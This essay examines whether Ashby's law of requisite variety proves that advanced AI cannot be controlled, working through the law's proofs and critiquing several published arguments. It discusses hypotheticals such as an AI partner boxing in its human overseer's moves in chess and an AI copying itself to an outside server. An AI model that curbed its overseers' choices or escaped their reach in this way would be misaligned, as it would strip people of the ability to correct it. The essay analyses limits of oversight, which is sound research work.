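# Objections to Reading the Law of Requisite Variety as Proof That AI Cannot Be Controlled

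## What the law of requisite variety says

The law of requisite variety is a theorem about regulation, which means keeping some quantity steady despite disturbances. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published it in 1956 as part of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Roughly, a regulator with only a few distinct responses can cancel only a few distinct disturbances, and whatever it fails to cancel affects the result. In one of Ashby's examples, a press photographer has twenty subjects that all differ in exposure and distance. The camera needs at least twenty settings to bring every negative to the same density and sharpness.

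Some writers have since applied the law to artificial intelligence. They treat an AI's possible actions as the disturbances and its human overseers as the regulator, observe that the AI has far more options than the humans, and infer that humans cannot control it. This inference is the impossibility reading of the law. How much of it holds depends on what Ashby proved and what his proof assumes.

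### Ashby's game

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, describes regulation as a game in which two players choose an outcome from a table. D, the disturbance, first picks a row. R, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The cell where the two meet is the outcome, E. D stands for anything that would push outcomes away from where the regulator wants them, such as a gust against an aircraft or a cold flask in a warm water bath. R is whatever selects the responses, whether a person, an institution, a machine or some combination. Ashby lets a single move by D have any number of components, such as a whole pattern of trains converging on a signalman, so D can also stand for an AI's conduct.

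Variety here means the number of distinguishable items in a set or, in bits, the base-2 logarithm of that number.

In Ashby's first table, three rows by three columns, each of the outcomes a, b and c appears once in every row, so R can force any of them. Ashby uses this to connect regulation to control. If R can hold any chosen outcome against D, then whoever gives R its orders controls the outcome. In his second table, which has five rows and four columns, R can always force a or d, but it cannot force b when D plays the third row, and it can never force c, which does not appear in the table.

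Little is true of every table of this sort, so Ashby adds the restriction that no outcome may occur twice in the same column. This means that for a fixed response, different disturbances give different outcomes. R must therefore use different responses to get the same outcome from two disturbances.

The counting bound follows quickly. Let the table have r rows and c columns. R's strategy picks one cell in each row, r cells in all. Any one outcome occurs at most once per column, so at most c of the chosen cells can share it. The chosen cells must then contain at least r/c different outcomes:

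number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

Taking logarithms gives V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R), where V is variety in bits. Ashby calls this form the law of requisite variety in section 11/7 and summarizes it as "only variety can destroy variety".

The law sets a lower bound on the variety of outcomes, which a regulator may not be able to reach. Ashby's example is a table of letters with nine rows and three columns, where r/c is 3. The regulator, R, can do no better than five different outcomes there, because no two of rows 1, 4, 5, 7 and 9 share a letter, so each needs its own outcome. Ashby accepted this gap because he wanted the least variety possible if everything in the table fell as favourably as it could.

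A more regular table of the same size does reach the floor. Its disturbances are numbered 0 to 8, R's responses are 0, 3 and 6, and the outcome is the remainder when the sum of the disturbance and the response is divided by 9.

| Disturbance | Response 0 | Response 3 | Response 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | **1** | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | **2** | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | **0** |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | **1** |
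| 5 | 5 | 8 | **2** |
| 6 | 6 | **0** | 3 |
| 7 | 7 | **1** | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | **2** | 5 |

Each column contains every number from 0 to 8 exactly once, so the restriction holds. Adding 0, 3 or 6 never changes the remainder on division by 3, so the disturbances fall into three groups (0, 3, 6; 1, 4, 7; and 2, 5, 8), and each leads only to outcomes in its own group. Any strategy for R must therefore allow at least one outcome from each group. The bold cells mark a strategy that allows only 0, 1 and 2, which is three outcomes, or 9/3. If R had all nine responses from 0 to 8, it could choose the one that brings each sum to 0 or 9, and the outcome would always be 0.

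### The same bound in bits

Counting does not account for how often each disturbance occurs, or for the possibility that R's answer does not fit D's move. Ashby's second proof, in section 11/8, drops both simplifications by using entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. For a variable X whose states have probabilities p, the entropy H(X) is −Σ p log₂ p bits, which equals log₂ n when X has n equally likely states. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains when Y is known.

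Ashby explains why low H(E) means good regulation by imagining that he is shopping for a water bath. He tests two models for a day against similar disturbances and compares the temperature records. The better bath is the one whose record gives him no information about the draughts and cold flasks that disturbed it.

The derivation has five steps.

1. The joint uncertainty of D and R splits in two ways, so H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R).
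2. The no-repeats restriction becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R): with the response fixed, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance.
3. Putting the second line into the first gives H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R), and the right-hand side is the joint entropy H(R,E).
4. A joint entropy never exceeds the sum of its parts, so H(R,E) ≤ H(R) + H(E).
5. Therefore H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

If the disturbance determines R's response, H(R|D) is zero and the bound becomes H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R), which is the counting result again.

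In the longer form, H(R) − H(R|D) is the mutual information between regulator and disturbance, I(R;D), as Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso (2015) point out in *Towards Quantum Cybernetics*. This is the number of bits that the response carries about the disturbance. The law can therefore also be written as H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(R;D). Read this way, a large repertoire helps only to the extent that the regulator matches its responses to the disturbance.

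The nine-disturbance table shows how much regulation depends on R's knowledge of the disturbance. If all nine disturbances are equally likely, H(D) is 3.170 bits. The bold strategy uses each response a third of the time, so H(R) is 1.585 bits, and 1.585 bits of outcome remain, which is log₂ 3. If R instead picks among its three responses at random, without seeing the disturbance, H(R) is still 1.585 bits, but so is H(R|D). The two cancel, and the outcome keeps all 3.170 bits. Heylighen and Joslyn (1993) observe in *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* that a greater variety of responses also makes selection harder and increases the knowledge needed to select well.

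The game also assumes that R finishes acting before the disturbance reaches the outcome, which is anticipatory regulation. A thermostat is an error-controlled regulator instead, because it responds only after the temperature has drifted.

### What the environment absorbs

Real environments often break the no-repeats restriction. A tortoise's shell, for example, turns a wide range of blows and bites into the same negligible jolt, so the tortoise needs no particular response to most of them. Ashby contrasts the tortoise with an unarmoured fencer, who has to watch, predict and parry.

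Section 11/9 extends the law to tables where the surroundings do part of the work. Suppose each outcome occurs k times in a column instead of once. Up to kc of R's chosen cells can then share an outcome, and the bound weakens to r/(kc), or in logarithms

V(E) ≥ V(D) − log₂ k − V(R).

The entropy version changes in the same way. Ashby replaces the second step of the proof with H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R) − K, where K is the number of bits of disturbance that the environment can absorb while R does the same thing every time. K carries through the remaining steps unchanged. If the regulator's response is a function of the disturbance, the lower bound on H(E) becomes H(D) − K − H(R).

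If damping between the nine-disturbance table and the result makes 0, 1 and 2 all come out as "low", 3 to 5 as "middle" and 6 to 8 as "high", every outcome occurs three times in each column and K is 1.585 bits. The floor falls to 3.170 − 1.585 − 1.585 = 0. The bold strategy, unchanged, holds the outcome at "low" against all nine disturbances with three responses. Similarly, one column of Ashby's five-row table gives the outcome a in four of the five rows, so R needs only one more response for the remaining row.

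In *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online cybernetics reference work Principia Cybernetica, Heylighen and Joslyn call K "buffering". They warn that the commonly cited wording, that the regulator needs at least as much variety as the disturbances, leaves out K and "does not hold in general". Their example is a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment using two actions, more random movement or less. It is not a very good example, because a bacterium acts repeatedly and n two-way choices make 2ⁿ possible sequences, so its variety over time is much larger than two. The tables above support the warning without this example.

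The unqualified wording still appears, including in work on AI. *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (Cody, Shadab and colleagues, 2022) gives the minimum variety of outcomes as V(D) − V(R) or zero, whichever is larger, and states that a stable regulator must have at least as much variety in its output as the regulated system has in its input. The floor of zero is right because variety cannot be negative, but the formula omits K and holds as an equation only for the most favourable table that obeys the no-repeats restriction.

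Ashby's law concerns which arrangements are possible in a rectangular table. It "owes nothing to experiment", he writes in section 11/10, and no new circuit or material could overturn it, just as none could make three objects form a square. Dewhurst (1991) objects in *The Status of Requisite Variety* that the principle is "a limited tautology", and that designers who mistake it for an empirical truth may overlook effective controllers. Ashby and Dewhurst agree, then, that the law is not an empirical finding. Anyone who applies it still has to find out whether the actual situation has a table with few repeats, and how big K is. An engineer can measure K for a water bath, but the theorem does not supply it.

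### The regulator as a channel

To fit its response to the disturbance, R must receive information about D and pass it to the table. Ashby therefore draws R as a transmitter between D and the table, and restates the law in section 11/11: "R's capacity as a regulator cannot exceed R's capacity as a channel of communication." The mutual-information form shows this, because I(R;D) cannot exceed the information that the channel from D to R carries.

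Suppose R is shut in a room with three levers, one for each response in the nine-disturbance table, and a wire from an observer outside who sees each disturbance. The bold strategy needs three signals: one for disturbances 0 to 2, one for 3 to 5 and one for 6 to 8. If the wire can carry only two different signals, a strategy that fixes one lever for each signal can use only two of the three levers. The counting bound rises to 9/2, so there must be at least five outcomes. The minimum for this table is six, because each of the three families needs two outcomes.

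Ashby's exercises apply the same arithmetic to a general facing ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers bring him intelligence, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours at two bits per letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, while the divisions' variety totals ten million. His own orders, at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, come to 360,000. Either limit makes complete regulation impossible. Generals still win battles, presumably because winning does not require complete regulation. Ashby also applied the law to politics. People commonly called Hitler's control over Germany total, but Ashby wrote that by the law it "amounted to just 1 man-power, and no more". He added that the future would have to test the statement, and that its chief virtue for the moment was to be exact and uncompromising.

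The language of channels comes from Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), whose Theorem 10 is closely related to Ashby's law. Someone sends a message x over a noisy channel, and y arrives. Shannon calls the remaining uncertainty about x, H(x|y), the equivocation. An observer who can see both x and y sends corrections over a second channel. If that channel's capacity equals the equivocation, the observer can encode the corrections so as to remove all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors. With less capacity, no encoding can achieve this. In Shannon's example, a channel carrying 1,000 binary digits a second with one in a hundred wrong has an equivocation of 81 bits a second, so the correction channel needs at least that capacity.

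Shannon proves the negative half by showing that, after a correction signal z, the remaining uncertainty is at least H(x|y) − H(z). This has the same form as H(D) − H(R). Ashby matches noise to disturbance and the correction channel to the regulator. He gives the message an entropy of zero because the regulator's task is to "transmit" constancy. In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958, reprinted 1991), Ashby says that he found the law while working on biological regulation and only later saw its connection with Shannon's work.

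Unlike Ashby's law, Theorem 10 also guarantees that a good code exists when there is enough capacity. Shannon's observer is free to design the code, whereas Ashby's regulator has to take the table as given, as "the hard external world". The law therefore states a necessary condition for regulation, not a sufficient one. A regulator with too little variety, after allowing for K, will certainly leave some spread in the outcomes, but one with plenty may still fail because the table is unhelpful or because R cannot observe D.

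A regulator may also reduce the entropy of the outcomes, H(E), while confining them to harmful values. Girolami and colleagues note that a focus on reducing entropy does not distinguish one steady final state from another, and they suggest judging regulation by a cost function instead. In the nine-disturbance table, R can confine the outcomes to 0, 1 and 2 or just as easily to 6, 7 and 8. H(E) is 1.585 bits either way, even if 0, 1 and 2 are harmless and 6, 7 and 8 are fatal. Ashby judged a regulator by whether the outcomes stay inside an acceptable set, which H(E) does not measure.

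## How the law is used to argue that advanced AI cannot be controlled

Ashby applied his law to generals and to a dictator. Writers who apply it to AI mostly do so in a sentence or two of a longer work and leave several steps unstated. The full argument needs five premises.

1. The AI's actions are the disturbances, and humans are the regulator.
2. The AI has more variety than the humans, meaning that it can do more distinguishable things than they have distinguishable responses.
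3. Each distinct action needs its own response.
4. Humans must supply every response themselves, and in time.
5. A shortfall in variety is a loss of control.

Therefore humans cannot control the AI.

The first two premises describe a table in Ashby's game with more rows than columns. Premise 3 comes from his no-repeats restriction, under which the buffering term K is zero. Premise 4 limits V(R) to what people can select unaided in the time they have. If all four hold, the theorem implies that some variety must remain in the outcomes. Premise 5 equates that remaining variety with a loss of control, but nothing in Ashby's proof supports this. None of the writers below commits to all five premises.

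### The AI as disturbance or as regulator

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, draws the most sweeping conclusion, that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled". The phrase comes from the abstract of *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the journal version of *On Controllability of AI* (2020). Both versions include the passage on Ashby. In the 2020 paper, he asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. He says he is looking for a mathematical impossibility, not just a problem that nobody can see how to solve. He grants that people can fully control a program that plays tic-tac-toe, but he concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because anyone who could control that could also handle the easier cases.

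The law plays a small part in Yampolskiy's argument. His own proof starts from the paradox that a strictly obedient AI, if ordered to disobey, fails to follow the order whatever it does. He then collects limits from thirteen fields, from control theory to physics, and the law appears under control theory. Most of that passage is quotation, including a long extract from Ashby's 1958 paper and a summary of Touchette and Lloyd's work on how much information can help a controller. He admits that quoting this way forces him to cherry-pick, and he urges readers to consult the originals.

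His own inference from Ashby takes two sentences. In the first, he argues that people must control machines and not the reverse, that people cannot model a superintelligence, and that Ashby showed a model to be necessary for control. This relies on the good regulator theorem, a separate result that Ashby published with Roger Conant in 1970. The second sentence uses the law of requisite variety, with the superintelligence as the regulator and the nearly infinite possibilities of the real world as the disturbances. The AI needs enough variety to meet these disturbances safely. He argues that such an AI would have to create new knowledge, and that nobody could limit its range of outputs without taking away the variety it needs.

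This almost reverses premise 1. The law implies only that the AI needs many responses. The conclusion that human control fails depends on a later step, Yampolskiy's claim that nobody can restrict those responses. In the nine-disturbance table, a regulator needs all nine responses to hold the outcome at 0. But if it also had a tenth response that set fire to the building, an overseer could remove that one without impairing regulation. The argument therefore also has to assume that people cannot separate the dangerous outputs from the necessary ones. That may well be true of a system that invents its own responses, since nobody could list them beforehand. This assumption is about prediction, though, and does not follow from Ashby's theorem.

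*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trade-off. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and it makes requisite variety one of four conditions for control. Another condition is that the parts of a system pursue goals compatible with those of the whole, and enforcing this usually reduces the variety that the parts can exercise. For example, a delivery company that gives its drivers complete discretion gains flexibility but also gives them more ways to work against it. The paper says that one often cannot maximise both variety and compatibility, which leaves open whether one can have enough of both.

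*The Queen's Dilemma*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, puts AI on the side of the disturbance. Its survey of related work states that Ashby's law "suggests fundamental limits to human control over more capable systems", but does not explain how. In the comments, a reader who had found the counting bound on Wikipedia asked how capability was supposed to translate into variety. The reader guessed that the human was meant to be the regulator and the AI the disturber, with more moves available to the more capable side.

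The author answered with the version of the law that treats the regulator as a channel. Here the disturbances come from the advanced AIs that fill the human environment. Regulating their effects on what the author called our "cognitive genetic material" places some requirement on the capacity of a correction channel. The quoted phrase echoes Ashby's remark that a species survives by keeping disturbances from reaching its gene-pattern. The author distinguished this use of the law from arguments that an AI must itself be complex to cope with a complex environment. Yampolskiy's use is closer to those arguments.

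The reply changes what the regulator is trying to hold steady from the AI's behaviour to something about people, perhaps their values or ways of thinking. Someone in a good raincoat stays dry without controlling the rain, and people might likewise protect what they care about without controlling what AIs do. The author conceded that this might seem "a bit alien to the concept of control". The reply does not estimate the capacity the channel would need or answer the reader's question about capability.

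### Capability, variety and complexity

That question matters for premise 2, because capability and variety are different quantities. A chess program that always plays the same best move in a given position has less variety in its play than a beginner who moves at random, but it is far harder to beat. Chin and colleagues distinguish between intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, and effective variety, which is what it will do. A more capable AI plausibly has more intrinsic variety. Whether it also has more effective variety depends on its goals and the constraints it works under.

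Because entropy depends on probabilities, an overseer who expects the AI to behave as it usually does could use a lower value for H(D) than one who has to prepare for anything the AI might do. Premise 2 is easiest to defend under the second overseer's assumptions.

The chess game in *The Queen's Dilemma* shows another way the gap can open. An AI plays White, while a human and a second AI share Black. The human may move only the queen, and only after rolling a six on a die, and may also pass. The second AI moves on all other turns and may use any piece, including the queen. The die represents the difference in speed between human and machine decisions. If the human tells the second AI to put winning above everything, it may arrange the other pieces so that the queen can do little harm. The human keeps the formal right to move the queen, but those moves matter less and less.

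In terms of the law, the AI partner has reduced V(R). A queen in the middle of an empty board has 27 moves. Adding the option to pass makes 28 choices, or 4.8 bits. Since a six comes up on average once in six rolls, the human's choices carry at most 0.8 bits per Black turn. If the partner leaves the queen only three open squares, the figure falls to 0.33 bits. An AI that acts on the same world as its overseers could remove some columns from Ashby's table.

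A commenter on the essay objected that the human in this story wants to play as well as to win, so a partner that shared the human's goals would give up some chance of winning to let the human take part. This is a good objection to the claim that perfectly aligned AI would restrict people, but it doesn't change the arithmetic, and an AI partner that cares only about winning still has a reason to box in the queen.

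Chin and colleagues describe how AI can widen the gap between human variety and the variety of the environment from both sides. AI can lower human variety when people lose skills through relying on it, or when organisations cut staff in the false belief that AI can replace them. It can raise the variety of the environment when people flood courts with AI-generated fake evidence or journals with fake submissions. People can lose control in this way even if no AI gains it, and even with systems far below superintelligence. Among these works, this is the best support for premise 2, but it supports only the claim that AI can widen the gap, not that the AI's variety always exceeds the humans'.

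The clearest support for premise 3 comes from a paper that is not about controlling AI. In *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization*, Gershenson (2014) uses the unqualified wording of the law, without K. He writes that if the controlled system has ten states, the controller needs enough variety to respond appropriately to each of them. His example is an industrial robot that installs four types of screw and must therefore distinguish at least four situations. With two more types of screw, it must distinguish six.

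Gershenson then extends the law to complexity. He follows the complexity scientist Yaneer Bar-Yam in treating variety as a synonym for complexity, and arrives at a "law of requisite complexity", under which an efficient active controller must be at least as complex as what it controls. Anyone who accepted this could argue that a superintelligence cannot be controlled because it would be more complex than its overseers. They would not need to count actions, find out which of them affect the outcome, or measure K.

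The extended law does not follow from Ashby's, at least not with Gershenson's measure of complexity. He multiplies emergence, which is Shannon information scaled to lie between 0 and 1, by self-organization, which falls as emergence rises. Complexity is therefore lowest under complete order and complete randomness. Nine equally likely disturbances are completely random, so they have the lowest possible complexity, and almost any controller would be complex enough for them. Under Ashby's law, however, they are the hardest set of nine disturbances to control, because their entropy is as high as possible.

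The extended law therefore needs its own evidence. Gershenson compares two ways of running traffic lights. Self-organizing lights came close to the theoretical optimum at all traffic densities, and were furthest from it when the traffic was more complex than the lights. This fits the idea that matching complexity helps, but lights with too little complexity still controlled the junction, if somewhat less efficiently.

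### Answering in time

Another version of the argument on LessWrong concerns speed. The author concludes that people who want to keep control of an increasingly complex system of AIs must greatly increase their cognitive throughput or eventually surrender control. To explain the law, the author uses the example of a robot vacuum cleaner in a four-room flat. If each button on the remote sends the robot to one room, a remote with three buttons cannot send it to the fourth.

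The paper notes in passing that sequences of button presses would make up for the missing button, up to whatever length the remote accepts. Three buttons and at most two presses give twelve possible messages, far more than four rooms require. Since the owner can make up for a missing button by taking more time, a small repertoire of responses is a weaker reason for worry than a slow one.

The formal definition in the same version also differs from Ashby's. It sorts outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and defines the requisite variety of a set of disturbances as the size of the smallest set of responses that can produce an acceptable outcome for every disturbance. In the nine-disturbance table, the requisite variety is only three if the acceptable outcomes are 0, 1 and 2. The definition therefore does not rely on premise 3.

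The author next imagines people overseeing an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning an AI that can do most of what people can. The assumptions are generous. This AGI reports truthfully, never fails to notice a potential problem and asks the humans whenever it is unsure. The disturbance is the state of the AGI at the moment it asks. As the system grows, one of four things might happen:

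- **The questions outrun the people.** Human capacity stays where it is, the variety of the questions keeps growing, and people lose the ability to steer even though the AGI wants them to.
- **The people speed up.** They enhance their own thinking enough to keep pace.
- **The flow of questions levels off.** The system becomes more complex, but the number of important decisions per unit of time stays about the same. The author thinks that this would take extreme luck.
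- **The questions come to an end.** People convey a finite amount of information about what they want, and this is enough for good. The amount might be small. It might also be about as large as a description of a human brain, in which case the AGI would have to keep consulting people, or simulations of them, on major decisions.

The conclusion that humans must speed up or surrender control covers only the first two cases. In the third, people keep control at their present speed, and in the fourth, they may not need to monitor the system at all. The author calls this part of the argument speculative, and the argument against human control here depends on a forecast that the third and fourth cases will not occur.

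As an example of the first outcome, suppose 100 reviewers each settle 50 questions a day, choosing one of eight answers for each question. Together they settle 5,000 questions a day and send at most 15,000 bits. They can keep up with a system that sends them 5,000 questions a day, but if it grows until it sends 20,000, three quarters of the questions will go unanswered, however wise the reviewers are.

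This half of premise 4, that human responses come too slowly, has the widest support. Yampolskiy considers combining a person and an AI into a single cyborg, and predicts that the human brain would become a bottleneck and the combined system would eventually leave it out. Chin and colleagues give examples that don't involve AI. A missile defence that can shoot down any one missile may fail against a thousand at once, and an intruder has two and a half minutes to work on a door that a guard passes every three minutes.

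The other half, that humans must supply all the responses themselves, has much less support. Chin and colleagues reject it because, in their account, whoever sets a goal can pursue it through any combination of people, organisations and machines. The closest thing to a defence is a remark by the economist Joshua Gans, quoted by Yampolskiy, that if people face a control problem when they switch on a more powerful AI, so does an AI that switches on one more powerful than itself. Handing the work to a machine would then only pass the problem on to that machine.

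The table shows where each work stands on the premises.

| | 1. AI disturbs, humans regulate | 2. AI has more variety | 3. One response per action | 4. Humans respond alone and in time | 5. Shortfall means loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | Reversed where he uses the law | Yes | Not stated | Humans are too slow | Yes, for superintelligence |
| LessWrong argument from speed | Yes | In the first scenario | No | In the first scenario | Yes |
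| *The Queen's Dilemma* | Yes | Assumed | Not stated | Humans are too slow | By degrees |
| Gershenson | Not about AI | Not about AI | Yes | Not about AI | Not about AI |
| Chin and colleagues | In part | AI can widen the gap | No | No | By degrees |

### Three conclusions of different strength

"Humans cannot control advanced AI" can mean that they would have no control, that their control would be incomplete, or that they could not control it at their present bandwidth.

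The law gives very little support to the claim that people would have no control at all. In its mutual-information form, with buffering, the bound is H(E) ≥ H(D) − K − I(R;D). The regulator contributes nothing only when I(R;D) is zero, which would mean that human responses carried no information about what the AI was doing. Having fewer responses than the AI has actions does not imply this. Suppose an AI has 2²⁰ possible actions, a little over a million, and its overseers have 2¹⁰ responses. Without buffering, the overseers could narrow the outcomes to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, on the most favourable table, which is a great deal of control. Yampolskiy does say that people have no control in one arrangement, where an AI acts on its own view of what is good for them without waiting for orders, but he bases this on the nature of the arrangement and not on Ashby's law.

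The claim that complete control is impossible does follow from the first four premises. It is also the conclusion Yampolskiy states most carefully, when he writes that nobody can guarantee both safety and control with 100% certainty. But the claim is true of nearly everything. Chin and colleagues hold that no entity has absolute control, partly because no system has enough variety to counter every possible disturbance. In their example, a delivery company gets its parcels delivered without controlling how its drivers steer.

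Yampolskiy adds that partial control is probably insufficient in most cases, and that there is no partial safety where human existence is at stake. Premise 5 thus rests on the size of the stakes. In the 1,024-outcome example, the danger depends on whether any of the remaining outcomes is a catastrophe, which the law does not determine. Yampolskiy also allows that people could give up some of an AI's capability in return for some control, and get a system that is still very beneficial and carries only a limited risk. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that partial safety does not exist, unless the claim covers only the self-improving superintelligence of his worst case.

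The argument from speed supports the third conclusion, that people cannot control advanced AI at present human bandwidth. It compares the rate at which an AI produces situations that need a human answer with the rate at which people can answer. Either rate can change, so whether the conclusion holds may vary between systems and over time.

### The argument at its strongest

A defender does best to drop the first conclusion and build on the third. Ashby allowed a single move to have many components, so a whole day of an AI's conduct can count as one disturbance and a whole day of human answers as one response. Suppose the AI produces disturbances at an average rate of d bits a second, the environment absorbs k of those bits, and people can match their responses to the disturbances at no more than r bits a second. If these rates hold, then after t seconds the record of outcomes contains at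 least

(d − k − r) × t

bits that nobody has regulated away. With d at 1,000, k at 900 and r at 50, that is 50 bits a second, or 180,000 an hour. An environment that absorbs nine tenths of the disturbance does not save the overseers here.

This total is not alarming by itself, because the record of a slightly jittery thermostat also grows by some number of bits every hour. The defender has to add that an AI's unregulated effects, unlike a thermostat's errors, can persist and build on one another. For example, a program copied to an outside server is still there the next day.

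With that addition, the argument has several strengths. It does not require a hostile AI. In the LessWrong scenario, the overseers fall behind an AI that is honest and wants their guidance. More computers and more copies of a system can raise d, while r depends on human brains, which change slowly if at all. A capable AI may also reduce k by finding effects that nothing in the environment absorbs, and reduce r in the ways Chin and colleagues describe. If the overseers use other AIs to help, Gans's remark applies to those AIs. Because the inequality is a theorem, anyone who rejects the conclusion has to show that a premise is false or that the numbers are wrong.

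In the passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Ashby compares his law with the conservation of energy, which at first seemed only to forbid things such as perpetual motion but later proved very useful to engineers. He hoped that the limits set by his law would likewise lead scientists to find new strategies for complex systems rather than give up. For AI, the first strategy to abandon would be having people inspect and respond to every action of a fast system one at a time.

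## Keeping outcomes out of a bad set without matching every method

Having people respond to a fast AI's actions one at a time makes sense only if each action needs its own response, as premise 3 states. That premise holds when the overseers want one exact outcome and no outcome occurs twice in a column of the table. Real overseers rarely want one exact outcome. They would accept many outcomes and want to avoid the rest, so one response may work for many different actions.

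Ashby's account of regulation rests on a set of acceptable outcomes, though he often wrote as if a regulator had a single target because this made the theory easier to explain. He introduces the set with the example of a mouse trying to escape from a cat. The mouse survives whether it ends up with its head turned this way or that, warmer or cooler, or with two ears or one, but not if it ends up in four separate pieces. Ashby lists the states that count as a living mouse, and says that the mouse has survived an attack if the attack leaves it in one of them.

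He then divides the outcomes of any regulated system in the same way, into a "good" set, η, and a "bad" set containing everything else. For a water bath, the good set might be the temperatures between 36 and 37°C. For an automatic pilot, it is every combination of yaw, pitch and roll within certain limits. For a railway signalman, a good outcome must certainly involve no train collisions, and probably meet other conditions too. The regulator succeeds if the outcome is always in the good set.

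### How many responses an acceptable set requires

Suppose that there are r disturbances. Each response brings some of them into the acceptable set and leaves the others outside. Let m be the largest number that any one response brings in. Then c responses can deal with at most c × m disturbances between them, and a regulator that deals with all r must have

number of responses ≥ number of disturbances / m.

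Under the no-repeats restriction, each acceptable outcome occurs at most once in a column. A single response can therefore handle at most one disturbance per acceptable outcome, so m cannot exceed the number of acceptable outcomes. It equals that number if some column contains all of them. If each outcome can occur k times in a column, m can be up to k times that number.

This follows from the counting bound. Ashby proved that c responses leave at least r/c different outcomes. Those outcomes fit inside an acceptable set of size a only if a is at least r/c, so c must be at least r/a. The reply is therefore consistent with the theorem but contradicts premise 3, which describes the special case in which a is 1.

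The nine-disturbance table shows how much the number of responses R needs depends on the target. The outcome in this table is the remainder when disturbance plus response is divided by 9, and R can now choose any response from 0 to 8. If only outcome 0 is acceptable, m is 1 and R needs all nine responses.

If 0, 1 and 2 are acceptable, m is 3 and the minimum number of responses falls to three. The strategy in bold in the original table achieves this minimum with responses 0, 3 and 6.

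Now let the acceptable outcomes be 0, 3 and 6. The set is the same size and at least three responses are still needed, but the responses that worked before, 0, 3 and 6, now fail for six of the nine disturbances, because each of them works only for disturbances 0, 3 and 6. Adding them to disturbance 1, for example, gives 1, 4 and 7, which are all bad. Responses 0, 1 and 2 together cover every disturbance here, although they would have failed for disturbances 3 to 6 under the previous target.

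For some targets, R needs more responses than the minimum set by the bound. If outcomes 0, 1 and 3 are acceptable, each response deals with three of the nine disturbances, so three responses are enough only if they don't overlap. Response 0 deals with disturbances 0, 1 and 3. Only responses 1, 7 and 8 deal with disturbance 2, and each of them also deals with one of the disturbances that response 0 covers. The same overlap occurs whichever response R starts from, so R needs a fourth response.

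| Acceptable outcomes | Minimum from the bound | Fewest responses that work | Responses that achieve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 to 8 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 3 | 0, 3, 6 |
| 0, 3, 6 | 3 | 3 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 0, 1, 3 | 3 | 4 | 0, 1, 3, 5 |
| 0 to 7 | 2 | 2 | 0, 1 |

One of Ashby's exercises illustrates the same point. A butler expects one of three guests but does not know which. Mr. A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs. B only gin or brandy, and Mr. C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs. B, so two bottles are enough for all three. If the cellar held whisky, gin and rum instead, the butler would have just as many bottles but could please only Mrs. B.

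In the nine-disturbance table, each response turns the nine disturbances into nine different outcomes, so the bound depends only on the share of outcomes that is acceptable. The same holds for larger tables of this kind. Suppose an AI has 2²⁰ actions, and each human response turns them into 2²⁰ different outcomes. If 99% of the outcomes are acceptable, the humans need at least two responses. If only one in a thousand is acceptable, they need at least about 1,000. Neither number would change if the AI had a thousand times as many actions and the shares stayed the same. On such a table, premise 2, that the AI has more variety than the humans, hardly affects the bound. Someone who thinks that most possible futures are tolerable and catastrophe is the exception will therefore find the law less demanding than someone who thinks that only a tiny share of them is tolerable.

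Meeting this low minimum does not guarantee that the overseers can avoid bad outcomes, because the no-repeats restriction applies only to columns, and a whole row can still be bad. If an AI has even one action that ends in catastrophe whatever the overseers do, they will fail against it however many responses they have. This is a more serious worry than a shortage of variety, and comparing the sizes of the two repertoires will not reveal it.

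Ashby recommends that a regulator with too little capacity to control everything choose what to control. An ecologist may achieve only a fraction of what he would like, but he can decide whether to direct his efforts against outbreaks of an infection or against its spread. A psychotherapist decides which symptoms to control and which to neglect. Overseers of an AI could likewise save their few responses for the outcomes that would do the most harm.

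### Unpredictable methods and predictable results

An AI's methods can vary far more than their results. The impossibility reading gets much of its appeal from the variety of methods, because a capable AI might do many things, including things nobody would think of. Ashby gives the example of a driver on a winding lane, who turns the steering wheel constantly to keep the distance between car and verge almost the same. Similarly, a searchlight following an aircraft swings through a wide range of angles, while the angle between beam and aircraft stays at zero. How much variety an observer finds depends on which quantity the observer records.

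Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has made a related point about chess. Anyone who could predict exactly where a stronger player would move could play those moves, and so would be at least as strong. A weaker player therefore cannot predict the moves, but can still predict who will win.

Suppose the stronger player has about 30 legal moves at each turn and the game lasts 40 turns. That gives 30⁴⁰ possible sequences of choices, or about 196 bits. But the result can only be a win, a draw or a loss, which is at most 1.6 bits. If the stronger player wins 99 games in 100 and loses the other, the uncertainty about the result is about 0.08 bits.

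An AI's effects may be predictable even if its actions are not. An overseer who only has to keep outcomes inside an acceptable set may not need to understand how the AI reaches them, just as the owner of a chess program can be confident that it will beat a visitor without being able to explain its moves.

For the visitor, though, the predictable result is a defeat. It has very low entropy, but it is in the visitor's bad set. In Ashby's terms, the program is the regulator and the visitor's moves are the disturbances, because the program steers the game back towards a win whatever the visitor tries. A more capable AI would presumably be better at reaching whatever it aims at, which would make the result easier to predict whether it is good or bad for people.

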